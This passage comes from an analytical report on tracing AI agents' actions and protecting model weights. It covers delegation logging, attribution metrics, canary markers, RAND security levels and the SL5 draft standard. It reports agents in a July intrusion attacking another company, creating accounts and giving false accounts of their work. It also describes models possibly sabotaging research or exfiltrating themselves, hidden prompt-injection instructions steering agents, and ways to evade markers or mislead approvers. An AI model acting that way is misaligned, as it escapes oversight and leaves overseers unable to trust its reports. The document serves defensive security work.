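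Hostile text is the hardest case, because every credential can be genuine. If the agent reads a document containing instructions to copy the weights to an outside address, its token is still valid, and Lind did delegate to it. Surapani and colleagues classify such prompt injection as a way to bypass authorisation, since the document's author uses Lind's authority through her agent. They argue that a service should check whether Lind's delegation covers the particular action, not just whether the agent has a credential.

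A narrow scope addresses much of this problem. The storage token in the example allows only a copy from cluster A to cluster B, so the storage service would refuse to send the files elsewhere. In a comment on the draft on the WIMSE mailing list, Songbo Bu makes a similar argument for separating the component that uses credentials from the one that plans. If hostile text misleads the planner, the other component still applies its own, narrower policy.

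The protection depends on when the scope is set. Lind gave her instruction at 09:14:03, and the agent requested its first token 84 seconds later. If the agent read the hostile document during that time and then chose the scope itself, its request could include the outside address. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to translate the task into rights before the agent requests them, but their draft does not cover how to do this. It is safer for the laboratory to derive the scope from Lind's instruction before the agent reads anything else, and to ask her if the agent later requests a broader scope.

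A hidden instruction can also stay within the scope. It might lead the agent to copy model M to cluster B when the test needs only a small configuration file, so that an accomplice with access to cluster B can take the weights from there. The copy would pass the storage service's checks, and the log would correctly name Lind and both agents. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, note that audit systems often record isolated events without consistently representing the user's intent or the delegation behind them. They propose linking intent, delegation, authorisation and execution in one trail. To trace this copy to the hidden instruction, an investigator would also need the document the agent had read.

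## Research on tracing an agent's action to its source

A laboratory that issues tokens naming both Mara Lind and her agent still has to find out how many of its agents' actions it can trace, because some services may not log the names and some actions may not be logged. Nian and colleagues define two measures for this. Neither depends on a particular kind of credential, so a laboratory can use them to compare its logs before and after a change.

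### Attribution completeness and chain depth

The organisation first decides which actions matter, such as tool calls, file operations and approvals. Each action has a true responsibility chain, running from the program that carried it out back to the person who started the work. An auditor starts at the program and follows this chain through the log until a name is missing.

Attribution completeness (AC) is the share of relevant actions for which the auditor recovers the whole chain:

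AC = actions with a fully recovered chain ÷ relevant actions.

Attribution chain depth (ACD) is the average number of names recovered per action, counting each program or person as one name:

ACD = total names recovered ÷ relevant actions.

Suppose that Lind's laboratory checks ten actions before it introduces delegated tokens:

| Actions | True chain, from executor to person | Names in each chain | Names recovered | Complete? |
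|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 file reads | Agent, Lind | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 job submissions | Job tool, agent, Lind | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 3 copies of weights | Storage service, scheduler, agent, Lind | 4 | 1 | No |
| 1 deletion, not logged | Storage service, agent, Lind | 3 | 0 | No |

Completeness is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%. Depth is (4 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 1 + 0) ÷ 10 = 1.7, whereas the true chains average 2.9 names. If the scheduler logged the agent's session and the storage service logged the job number, the auditor could recover all four names behind each copy. Completeness would then rise to 90% and depth to 2.6.

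A score of 60% would be misleading on its own, because the six traceable actions are routine and the auditor cannot trace any copy of the weights. The laboratory should therefore calculate completeness separately for its most sensitive files. Depth is harder to interpret, since recovering two names out of six gives the same score as recovering two out of two. Both measures also ignore any name that comes after a gap. If the storage log recorded the storage service and Lind but omitted the scheduler and the agent, the auditor would count only the storage service, although Lind's name is the one an investigator most needs.

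The auditor has to know the true chain to score the log. This is easy in a test, because the laboratory's own staff started the work. After a real theft nobody knows the chain, so a laboratory has to take these measurements in advance.

### Evidence from working systems

Nian and colleagues do not report either measure for any real system. Their evidence is indirect and comes from a security scan of six open-source agent projects. The scan produced 617 findings, 269 of them critical, and 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. The researchers argue that projects with such gaps are unlikely to keep trustworthy records. That may be right, but a tool can run a dangerous command and still log it accurately, so the number of findings is weak evidence about attribution.

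Their figures on delay come from Aegis, a program that members of the same group built to intercept an agent's tool calls before they run. Aegis checks each call against a policy, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed record. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. These times cover the whole check, so logging alone would add less. At the median delay, a task with 300 tool calls would take about 2.5 seconds longer, which hardly matters when a single model response takes 1 to 30 seconds.

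False alarms would be a greater burden. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, a task with 300 calls would produce three or four false alarms, and a person might need to look at each one.

Aegis does not record the full chain of delegation that led to a call, so it would improve evidence of what happened to the weights more than evidence of who was behind it.

Its records are well protected against later changes. Each includes a hash, a short digest calculated from the previous record, so anyone who alters an old record breaks the link to the next one. A digital signature lets an outsider check the records without trusting the system that produced them. But a signature cannot correct a false account, such as the ones some of OpenAI's agents gave in July, so the software has to observe each action itself. Signing an old log doesn't help either, because somebody may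 already have changed it.

For cases where the logs are missing, the group tested a method that hides a statistical pattern in the words each agent generates. An auditor with the right key can then estimate which agent wrote which part of a text. In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text correctly. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, its accuracy at naming agents was only 22% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for the alternatives. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so this result may be close to chance, although the alternatives' lower scores suggest that the test was harder than a simple guess. The method applies only to text that agents write, so it can't identify which agent copied a file of weights.

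All these tools come from the researchers' own group, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not yet fully audited any deployed system.

### Grouping actions by delegation

Even a complete chain of names may not show which instruction led to an action. If Lind asks the same agent to prepare a test and to tidy up old results within the same hour, the log entries for both tasks may name mlind and agent-5531. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, propose giving each delegation its own identifier and recording it with every action. Both work at Splunk, a Cisco company that sells software for analysing logs, so they have a commercial interest in more detailed logs.

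Engineers already use traces to record which calls triggered other calls. But an agent following one instruction may start several unconnected traces, and a trace may include work done under different delegations. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads two documents, searches a chat channel, posts a draft there and writes a report, and each of the five actions has its own trace. An investigator would find one task by grouping the entries for these actions by time, two by grouping them by tool, and five by grouping them by trace.

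Mishra and Sharad prove that nobody can in general recover the delegations from a log that doesn't record them, because the same entries fit more than one grouping. Another of their examples fails to show this, since its two supposedly different groupings contain the same entries, but the general proof doesn't depend on that example. The proof rules out certainty, but an investigator may still be able to make a good guess, especially when few agents are running.

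Under their proposal, a gateway between the agents and their tools creates the identifier and ties it to an authenticated person or service. Every entry must contain seven fields: the time, an event number, the delegation, the person, the agent, the tool, and a standard verb such as "read", "write", "share" or "invoke". Optional fields cover the file, its sensitivity and the parent delegation, which is the one from which an agent passed on part of its work. Leaving out event numbers, the log of Lind's copy might look like this:

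| Time | Delegation | Parent | Person | Agent | Tool | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:15:27 | D-71 | None | mlind | agent-5531 | Scheduler | Invoke job 88213 |
| 09:16:02 | D-72 | D-71 | mlind | transfer-88213 | Storage | Read model M on cluster A |
| 09:29:22 | D-72 | D-71 | mlind | transfer-88213 | Storage | Write model M to cluster B |

An investigator can now retrieve all three entries by searching for D-71 and its descendants. She can list the files by sensitivity, separate the work of the two agents, and check whether either sent anything outside the laboratory. She can also look for drift, where an agent begins to use a new kind of file although nobody has widened its authority. In Mishra and Sharad's example, an agent asked to summarise sales reads a table of employees' pay and then posts a detailed breakdown to a large chat channel.

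The parent field is optional, which is a weakness in the design. If it were left blank, a search for D-71 would miss both entries for the copy, although the mandatory person field would still lead to Lind.

The field also covers only formal delegation. In July, a gateway could have connected each of OpenAI's agents to the test that launched it, but not to the organiser whose note it was following. Nian and colleagues suggest that when several agents produce an outcome together, an auditor should reconstruct a network showing which agent's output influenced which. A network would describe what happened in July better than a chain does, but they have not tested the method on such a case.

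### How well delegation-based logging performed

Mishra and Sharad tested their approach mainly on simulated data, with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. The simulation included parallel work across several tools, teams of agents, and tasks with many failed attempts. The researchers measured recall, the share of a delegation's entries that a method recovered.

Grouping by trace recovered a median of 6% of the entries for parallel work and 4% for tasks with many failures. Grouping by delegation identifier recovered 100%, but the authors acknowledge that this was inevitable because the gateway had written that identifier into each entry. The 100% figure also covers only calls that pass through the gateway, which made up about 80% of the total in the simulation. An agent that reaches a tool by another route leaves no entry, and an investigator would notice that the entry was missing only if she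 expected one.

A combined method, which groups entries by trace, time, user, agent and tool, is closest to current practice. Its median recall was also 100%, but a method that put every entry into one group would score the same, and the paper does not report how many wrong entries the groups contained. The paper's text and table also disagree on whether this method or grouping by time alone recovered 79% or less for the worst-affected 5% of delegations in the parallel work.

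The claim that delegation identifiers help investigators is more plausible. By the paper's count, investigators need 6 to 14 steps of matching and conversion to answer questions with ordinary logs, but only one to three to answer the same questions with a delegation identifier. In a small test with real tool calls, the extra fields increased the average log entry from 341 to 588 bytes and added less than 0.3 milliseconds of delay for 95% of calls. According to the paper, both increases would probably be larger in a large deployment.

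### Actions that nobody intended

This scheme attributes each action to the delegation under which it ran, "regardless of whether actions were intended by the delegating principal". If a hidden instruction in a document causes Lind's agent to copy the weights, the log contains exactly the entries in the table above.

This rule is sensible for a log because the gateway cannot judge intention. If it left out actions that seemed unintended, an investigator searching for D-71 might never see the copy. But a manager who finds mlind in a column headed "Person" may treat the entry as a finding against that user, when it establishes only that the agent was using her authority.

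The gateway also stores no prompts or file contents, which protects privacy but leaves out the evidence that could clear Lind.

### Asking a vendor to find the agent

Delegation logs are useful only to people who have access to them. During the July intrusion, Hugging Face could see what the agents were doing on its systems but could not see the logs of whoever was running them. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) propose a way to address this problem. They first posted the paper in May, and a later version discusses the intrusion.

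Their method relies on the fact that many agents use a model on a vendor's servers. The operator may hide everything else, but whatever the agent passes to the model reaches the vendor, which records it under a customer's account. An investigator can therefore put a marker, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and ask the vendor to look for it:

1. An authorised investigator, acting for the victim, places the marker in content that the agent is likely to read. It could be an invented reference code in a list of files.
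2. The investigator notes when the agent read the content, and asks each participating vendor to search the sessions that were active around that time.
3. The vendor searches its own logs and ranks the sessions that contain the marker. The investigator does not see other customers' sessions.
4. The vendor warns or suspends the account, or passes the result on for investigation or legal process.

An investigator who can contact the agent, for example by answering its messages, can insert the marker directly. Otherwise she has to predict where the agent will go next and leave the marker there, with an alert that records when something reads it.

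A random code works very well for tracing an agent whose operator isn't hiding. In the experiments, the search recovered every code placed in conversations and in the responses of test servers. A long random code will almost never match another session by accident. The main risk is that the agent's software removes the code before the model sees it. On web pages, codes in the best visible-text positions survived more than 60% of the time, even when a language model extracted the content first.

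### Errors in the search

An operator who wants to avoid detection can rewrite incoming text and destroy an exact code. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested markers based on meaning or style, such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. Many ordinary sessions share any one of these properties, so the investigator uses a secret combination and the vendor looks for sessions with enough of them. These are the results with five properties and no attempt at evasion:

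| Agent's activity | Properties required, out of five | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Holding conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Solving hacking challenges | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

Wrong matches are a serious problem because the vendor searches many sessions and normally only one is correct. If 10,000 conversations were active at the time, a rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 wrong matches. A stricter test, requiring six properties out of nine, would reduce this to about 20 but find only 79% of the marked conversations.

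Repeating the test at another time would reduce the number of false matches. If the same 10,000 innocent accounts were active both times and the errors were independent, only about two would match twice (10,000 × 0.015² = 2.25). The true number would be higher, because a customer whose conversations usually have the chosen style would probably match again. The search therefore produces a list of suspects, and the researchers want the vendor's abuse team or a legal process to review it before anyone acts on it.

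Rewriting by an operator who knows how the system works reduced the vendor's success rate. The reduction was small for web pages, but in conversations the vendor missed most of the marked sessions at the setting in the table. In related tests, the same kind of rewriting removed names and numbers from conversations and made the hacking agent solve fewer challenges. Evasion can therefore degrade the agent's work, though a determined operator may accept that.

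A language model wrote the conversations used in the experiments, and the hacking agent faced 15 challenges that the researchers had built. None of the data came from a vendor's production logs. The researchers had only 150 unmarked hacking sessions for measuring the false-match rate, so each false match changes it by about 0.7 percentage points. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

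### Dependence on the vendor

The protocol fails if the vendor refuses to search. The investigator may also not know which vendor to ask, in which case she has to ask all of them. A vendor that doesn't take part becomes attractive to anyone planning an attack. The protocol cannot trace an operator who runs a model on their own machines.

The vendor must also still have the data. A search for a code needs the text the model received, linked to an account. A search for style or meaning needs that text or a stored copy of the model's internal activity. Chocron and colleagues suggest a short-lived store. This would be enough only if the victim notices the agent and makes the request before the vendor deletes the data.

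A successful search identifies only an account, which may belong to a company with thousands of employees or to someone whose key was stolen. Finding the responsible person then depends on the account holder's own logs. If Lind's agent had caused trouble at another company, the agent's vendor could have identified her laboratory, but the laboratory would have needed something like the delegation identifier to trace the action to her.

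In July, the operator and the vendor were the same company. A request to OpenAI would have worked only if OpenAI had searched its internal test runs as well as its customers' sessions. The search would probably have been easy, since OpenAI later used the location of the agents' message board, an accidental marker, to find their transcripts. If Hugging Face had planted a unique code in the data the agents read, and OpenAI had agreed to look for it, the companies might have made the connection days earlier.

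Such searches can also expose people who have done nothing wrong. A company could claim that an agent had caused harm so that a vendor would identify the critic or competitor using it. The researchers recommend that vendors accept requests only from authorised parties and record each request, because the person identified may never learn of the search.

### The cost of fuller logs

Few organisations appear to keep records as complete as these methods require. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They reviewed 89 sources, mostly research papers and standards, and concluded that few documented deployments achieve all of this reliably. Because they did not survey organisations, they give no percentage and could have missed companies that keep good logs but publish nothing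 about them. Surveying managers would have a different weakness, since they may believe they can trace an agent without ever having tried. Measuring attribution completeness on a sample of recent actions would give a better answer.

The identifiers take up little storage, so space is a poor reason to omit them. If a laboratory's agents take 10 million actions a day, Mishra and Sharad's extra 247 bytes per entry add about 2.5 gigabytes a day. The yearly total, 0.9 terabytes, is roughly the size of the one model that Lind's agent copied. Storage is a bigger constraint on keeping everything the agents read. At 50 kilobytes of text per action, that would take 500 gigabytes a day, about 200 times as much as the identifiers.

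Full text is also harder to protect. Aegis stores the complete arguments and output of each tool call, so a password that an agent passes to a tool could end up in the log, as stolen credentials did in Hugging Face's logs of the July attack. A thief who breaks into full logs might find credentials and research plans together and easy to search.

Chocron and colleagues ran their hacking agent against invented challenges in an isolated environment, but a few of its raw logs still contained personal details that they could not remove without distorting the data. They therefore withheld the conversation logs for the entire dataset. A laboratory's everyday logs would contain far more personal information, because employees write to agents about colleagues, deadlines and their own mistakes.

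Nian and colleagues acknowledge that comprehensive records can conflict with data minimisation, the principle in European law that an organisation should collect no more personal data than it needs. They suggest selective recording, redaction and restricted access, but have not established which of these would preserve enough detail for an audit.

A reasonable compromise is to keep identifiers longer than text. The laboratory could keep the delegation, person, agent, file and time for several years, and store the full text for a shorter period on a separate system, with two people required to approve any access. If each long-term entry included a hash of the text, an investigator could confirm that nobody had altered the text. The hash should use a secret key, since otherwise anyone who saw it could discover a short password by hashing likely guesses until one matched.

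Deciding how long to keep the text is difficult. Google could still date Linwei Ding's first uploads 19 months later using only the upload log, without a record of everything he had typed. But a hidden instruction exists only in the text. If the laboratory deleted the text after 30 days and discovered the copy of its weights after 60, it would still have the entries that name Lind but might have lost the document that could clear her.

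## Controls on copying model weights, and the SL5 draft standard

A complete log can show who copied a model's weights, but it can't undo the copying. Developers therefore also try to make copying difficult by keeping the weights in only a few places, requiring two people to approve access, and limiting how much data can leave. The data limit works no matter who is copying the weights. Approvals are only as reliable as the laboratory's knowledge of who gave them and on what information.

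### RAND's five security levels

Much of the vocabulary for these controls comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a system at each level should withstand. SL4 covers operations that leading state-sponsored groups can mount more than 100 times a year. SL5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states make their top priorities. RAND judged in the report that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

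The weights of leading models already took up terabytes at that time, which made an unauthorised copy easier to notice or prevent. An engineer could memorise a model's design and leave with it, but could not memorise its weights.

RAND advises keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of well-protected systems and limiting who can reach them. One copy on a less secure machine undoes the protection of the others, so the checkpoint that OpenAI found late mattered even though it received little traffic.

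Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them is reduced to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND points out that most uses of a model do not require unrestricted access to the weights file. An interface could let researchers run the model without letting them copy it. For example, Mara Lind needed a test to run on cluster B but did not need to read the weights herself.

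Keeping the list of people who can copy weights short also helps after a theft. Only 14 people had access to Bruce Ivins's suite, few enough for investigators to examine each person's late visits. But a short list doesn't help if the thief is on it and has a reason to be there. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reproduces RAND's list of attacks, which includes bribery, extortion, placing a candidate in a job, and access that the organisation has approved. The records of a theft through approved access could look like the records of normal work, as Edward Snowden's downloads did.

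### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they do

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes stronger protections that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before establishing whether the model needed them. Anthropic says it uses more than 100 security controls, mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers. The controls include two-party authorization for access to weights and a rule that only listed programs may run on certain devices. The announcement does not specify whether an approval covers a single copy or a period of access. This matters for attribution because two people who approve a week of access cannot vouch for each copy their colleague makes that week.

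Anthropic also limits the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold weights. If unusual traffic suggests that weights are leaving, its security systems can block that traffic. In May 2025, the company called these limits preliminary and said it expected to lower them until it would be very difficult to steal a model before somebody noticed. To set the limits, Anthropic had to work out what data was leaving its systems and why, which improved its ability to detect intrusions.

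That month Anthropic also narrowed the range of thieves its protections were meant to stop. On 14 May it amended its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, to exclude sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Previously it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic still promised protection against basic insider risk, but defined this as risk from people without persistent or time-limited access to systems that process weights. The commitment therefore left out the employees best placed to copy a model, such as an administrator with standing access like Snowden's at the NSA.

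The exclusion limited what Anthropic promised, but its controls may still have protected against insiders, since two-party authorization is aimed at people who have access. Anthropic also named sophisticated insiders as an area for further work and has since rewritten the policy.

After the July intrusion, OpenAI went further with one model and blocked even its own researchers from accessing it. That works for a model the company has stopped using, but a laboratory still training a model has to let some people and programs access its weights every day.

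### Enclaves, doors and clearances in the SL5 draft

RAND described SL5 in outline, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose detailed requirements for it in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that aims to enable leading laboratories to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft's acknowledgements name security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, with a note that this does not imply endorsement. The Task Force writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice falls short of SL5, and that on the present course laboratories will probably automate AI research before they reach it.

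Version 0.1 of the draft dates from March 2026. A web edition of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, updated on 4 June, has the same version number and contains 43 controls. The controls supplement NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, and cover only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and a vetted workforce.

Thiergart and colleagues assume attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their main use case is a laboratory close to fully automating its own AI research, where agents would write and run experiments.

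The laboratory would do its sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, Weight Enclaves hold the systems that need direct access to the protected models, such as those for training and running them. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and no network may link two enclaves directly. All the equipment, including the computers researchers log in to, must be in Red Zones, which are rooms that meet a suitable subset of the rules for US intelligence facilities. The draft would therefore extend strong door checks from data centres to the offices where researchers work.

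Every entrance and exit of a Red Zone needs a vestibule with two interlocking doors, sensors that detect a second person, and a check of at least two credentials. Thiergart and colleagues say vestibules also prevent credential sharing, but that depends on which credentials the laboratory chooses. An employee can lend a colleague a card, as Linwei Ding did with his badge, and tell them the PIN.

The draft also bans cameras and microphones from Red Zones. The ban comes under a control on conferencing equipment, so it may not extend to security cameras. If it did, investigators would have no footage from inside the zones and would depend more on witnesses.

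Two-person integrity supplies those witnesses. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and only holders of the highest of five clearances may enter without an escort. Thiergart and colleagues call these clearances sensitivity levels, or SenL:

| Level | Checks | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Criminal-record checks and account audits; new screening every 18 months at SenL-1 | Confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
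| SenL-3 | Stricter than the levels below | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and referees | Acknowledging dual authorization; notice of travel |
| SenL-5, weight custodian | The same interviews, intensive monitoring and new screening every 13 months | Custodian procedures and restrictions after leaving |

Employees at every level fill in a disclosure form based on the one the US government uses for security clearances. A company can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use. The SL5 draft standard expresses doubt that this is enough against a determined state, and raises the question of whether governments would have to help.

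The escort rule could need many custodians. If 200 researchers work in Red Zones at once and one custodian can watch ten of them, the laboratory needs 20 custodians on every shift just to escort colleagues, and more to cover nights and holidays. Some of RAND's experts think only a few dozen people should be able to reach weights, which is hard to reconcile with this many custodians unless most of them have no access to the weights. The laboratory would also be using its most thoroughly vetted staff to watch colleagues work. An escort who watches ten screens may not understand what is happening on any of them, just as Ivins's technicians had difficulty understanding work they were doing themselves.

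### Signed code and hardware identities

Inside an enclave, computers may run only programs that the laboratory has tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody may write and run code there interactively. Agents run their experiments elsewhere on the network, in confined environments with few permissions. Nobody can list in advance every step an agent will take, but these rules make that less of a problem, because the agent can improvise outside the enclave while code it has just written cannot access the weights.

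A signature shows which key was used to approve a program, but not who wrote the program (possibly another agent) or who chose its settings on a particular day. A signed copying tool could send a model to cluster B or to a spare drive, depending on its instructions, so the laboratory also has to log each instruction and its source.

An attacker may also combine approved programs to leak weights. One program might convert weights to a different format, and another might write test results to an outgoing file. Neither leaks anything alone, but if someone feeds the first program's output into the second, the outgoing file contains weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the chip's firmware reject any sequence of operations that the laboratory has not approved. Another option is to fuse several operations into one larger program and verify it as a whole. They list as an open question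 whether these methods are feasible for real training work.

AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, would have their own identities. The manufacturer embeds a secret key in each chip, which the chip uses to prove its identity and which firmware it started with. Accelerators check one another's proofs before exchanging data. The weights stay encrypted until they are inside a chip, so a thief who controls the surrounding computer cannot read them.

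A laboratory could use these identities to keep track of its copies of a model. If the system logs the identity of each chip that decrypts the model, staff can list every place where it is running, even where it receives little traffic. The list would not include an unused file on a disk. The log could also show where and when the model ran, such as on accelerator 0417 at 09:40, but not whom it ran for, such as Lind.

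Current chips do not meet all the requirements. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depends on the host computer's processor, and commercial designs do not cover physical attacks. Adding the missing features takes years, so the draft urges laboratories to negotiate with manufacturers before the chips exist.

### Records that the draft leaves to other rules

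The SL5 draft standard has no controls from the audit-record family in NIST's catalogue, which includes AU-3 and AU-10, and its only control on identification covers accelerators. This is because the draft focuses on measures that take a long time to put in place, and a laboratory can usually change its logging much faster than it can construct a building. According to the draft, the complete standard will probably take most of its other controls from existing US government baselines for sensitive and classified systems.

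The draft standard would inherit the gaps in those controls. A laboratory could follow AU-3 and still lose Lind's name, and the draft would have to add IA-9, the control for identifying programs, unless another framework supplies it.

The draft requires staff to log the activities of anyone under escort, and the laboratory to keep a tamper-evident log of its checks on accelerators. A laboratory that kept only these records would have more information about an escorted visitor than about an AI agent that reads weights every night. RAND's measures for SL4, which SL5 includes, add hardware protection for monitoring logs, which would keep an intruder from altering an entry but would not supply a name that the entry lacks.

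Thiergart and colleagues describe a distinct form of insider threat, in which AI models might sabotage research or copy themselves out. They leave measures specific to this threat to later versions, because many defences against states also apply to it. This is true of enclaves and limits on outgoing data, which do not depend on who the thief is. It is much less true of personnel security, because the usual vetting does not work on a model. *SL5 Control Catalog*, an undated prototype of a tool for selecting controls, lists "AI as Insider Threat" among additional assumptions a user can choose. A laboratory that lets agents run its research should make that assumption from the start.

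### Whether an agent may request, approve or carry out a transfer

Under the draft, operations on weights need dual authorization, and at least one of the two approvers must be a SenL-5 custodian. The other could presumably be at SenL-4, the level at which employees first have to acknowledge the dual-authorization rules.

The laboratory can enforce the rule with approval software or by splitting a key. To split a key K, it generates a random string R of the same length and gives R to one person and K ⊕ R to the other. The symbol ⊕ stands for comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. Each share alone is a random string that reveals nothing about the key. Combining them restores it:

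R ⊕ (K ⊕ R) = K.

An administrator who controls approval software might skip the second approval, but cannot recreate a missing key share. The key becomes vulnerable when a machine combines the two shares, because that machine holds the whole key until it erases it.

The draft has no clearance level for agents and does not set out what they may do in a transfer. It is reasonable to let an agent request a transfer, because the agent is often the first to discover that a test needs a file, and the request alone does not move the file. The request should name both the agent and the person it works for. Limiting the number of requests would help approvers keep reading them.

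An agent should not be one of the two approvers. NIST's control refers to two "authorized individuals", which most naturally means people. Also, anyone who took control of the agent would gain its share of the key. An agent could still serve as an additional check, with the power to stop a transfer but not to approve one. If it made a mistake or an attacker influenced it, it could at worst delay work or miss a problem that the two people had also missed.

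A signed program with fixed settings should do the copying. The two approvals would specify the model, the destination and the number of copies, and the program would block any copy that didn't match. An agent could start the program but not change its settings.

People can approve a transfer without understanding it, especially if an agent has prepared a convenient summary. Suppose that a person who examines a harmful request wrongly approves it with probability p, and that the agent's summary makes a harmful request look harmless with probability s. If both approvers read only the summary, and their other mistakes are unrelated, a harmful request passes with probability

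s + (1 − s)p².

If one of them examines the request itself, the probability falls to

sp + (1 − s)p².

With p at 1%, the results are:

| What the approvers read | Summary misleads in 1% of harmful requests | Summary always misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Both examine the request | 1 in 10,000 passes | 1 in 10,000 passes |
| One examines the request, one reads the summary | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Both read the summary | 1 in 99 | All pass |

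The right-hand column applies when the agent itself is the problem, for example because a hidden instruction is steering it. The agent then writes both the harmful request and the reassuring description of it. Two signatures in the log would look like strong evidence of human control, although neither signer had seen what they were approving.

At least one approver should therefore see the details that the copying program will use, such as the file, its size and its destination, taken directly from the request. The custodian could also call Lind and ask what she needs. The log should record which version each approver saw, so that an investigator can tell whether two people checked the request independently or read the same summary.

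The draft is meant to keep hidden instructions from reaching agents at all. Data from outside must first go to an isolated staging area, where software screens it for hostile content and people review what the software flags. The laboratory also records which version of the software checked each item. If a document later turned out to have steered Lind's agent, investigators could find out when it arrived and which version had passed it. Thiergart and colleagues accept that no available screening is reliable against a sophisticated attacker, so approvers cannot assume that what an agent read was safe.

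### A limit on everything that leaves

The draft's limit on outgoing data does not depend on identifying anyone. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. This holds whatever method the thief used, and whether the thief is an employee, an intruder with a forged token or an agent.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware at the edge of each enclave to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if nobody notices an attempted theft. Anthropic's approach in 2025 relied more on detecting unusual traffic. The draft does not set a figure, because the right limit depends on the size of the model and the attacker. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so transferring it at 1 megabit per second takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

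| Rate at the boundary | Data per day | Time to remove one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second, as in Lind's laboratory | 108 terabytes | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.08 terabytes | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 108 gigabytes | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 10.8 gigabytes | 93 days |
| 0.1 megabits per second | 1.08 gigabytes | 2.5 years |

The limit has to apply to the boundary as a whole, not to each user. Suppose the laboratory replaced the shared limit of 10.8 gigabytes a day with a limit of 2 gigabytes a day for each identity. A thief with one identity would need 500 days to copy the weights, but 700 identities, about the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face, could move 1.4 terabytes a day and finish in 17 hours. An intruder who could create accounts, as OpenAI's agents did, could raise the total further. A device on the outgoing cable counts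 all bits, whichever account sent them, so creating accounts would not raise the shared limit.

The 93-day estimate could be too high for two reasons. First, a thief might round the weights from 16 bits per number to 4, which would reduce the model's quality somewhat but shrink the file to a quarter of its size and cut the time to about 23 days. Second, keeping the same model in four enclaves has a similar effect, because the thief can take a different quarter through each boundary. The laboratory should therefore set its limit for all enclaves combined, which is another reason to keep few copies. Legitimate traffic would slow the theft, because it uses some of the capacity.

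That traffic is also the main reason for objecting to a strict limit. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about rate limits. Some called them incredibly useful at little cost, and others said they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. At six bytes a word, 1 megabit per second carries about 20,000 words of plain text a second. That is enough for some 400 agents that each write 50 words a second, but a laboratory that serves millions of customers would need far more. The draft avoids this case by concentrating on internal research, where the outputs can be much smaller than the model. If they are not, the laboratory needs different controls, according to the draft.

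The laboratory can send less data out of the enclave by stripping out a model's written reasoning, combining results before sending them, or moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. Text also compresses much better than weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes that the most capable models only answer questions from a weaker model outside, which then writes the full text. A yes-or-no answer is a single bit, so a million answers a day would come to 125 kilobytes. At that rate, sending one terabyte would take about 22,000 years.

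*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends matching every message that leaves a server running a model to an incoming request, and checking the identity of the people who send requests. A program on the server could then no longer send data out unprompted. An accomplice could still send requests and receive pieces of the weights in the replies, but at 10 kilobytes a reply, the theft would take 100 million requests, all linked to the accomplice's account.

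A bandwidth limit designed for terabytes of model weights does little to protect smaller secrets. At 1 megabit per second, 10 megabytes of source code can be copied out in 80 seconds. A separate RAND report warns that insights into better training methods can leak through conversations or a glimpse of a screen. To protect such secrets, the laboratory still depends on knowing who had access to them.

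The calculation also assumes that all outgoing data passes through the limited channel. A computer gives off faint radio signals as it works, and Thiergart and colleagues think an advanced model might be able to vary these signals to communicate. They therefore require the enclaves to use shielded racks that reduce the power of the signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion.

Somebody must also be able to change the limit. If a research team persuades an administrator to raise it from 1 to 100 megabits per second for a weekend, the time needed to steal the weights falls from 93 days to 22 hours. The draft leaves each organisation to choose which commands need dual authorization, and changing this limit should be one of them. Attribution is also useful within the limit, because investigators could use a count of outgoing data for each identity to see which agent had begun to use most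 of the capacity, though the count would not cap a theft.

### Weights on a drive

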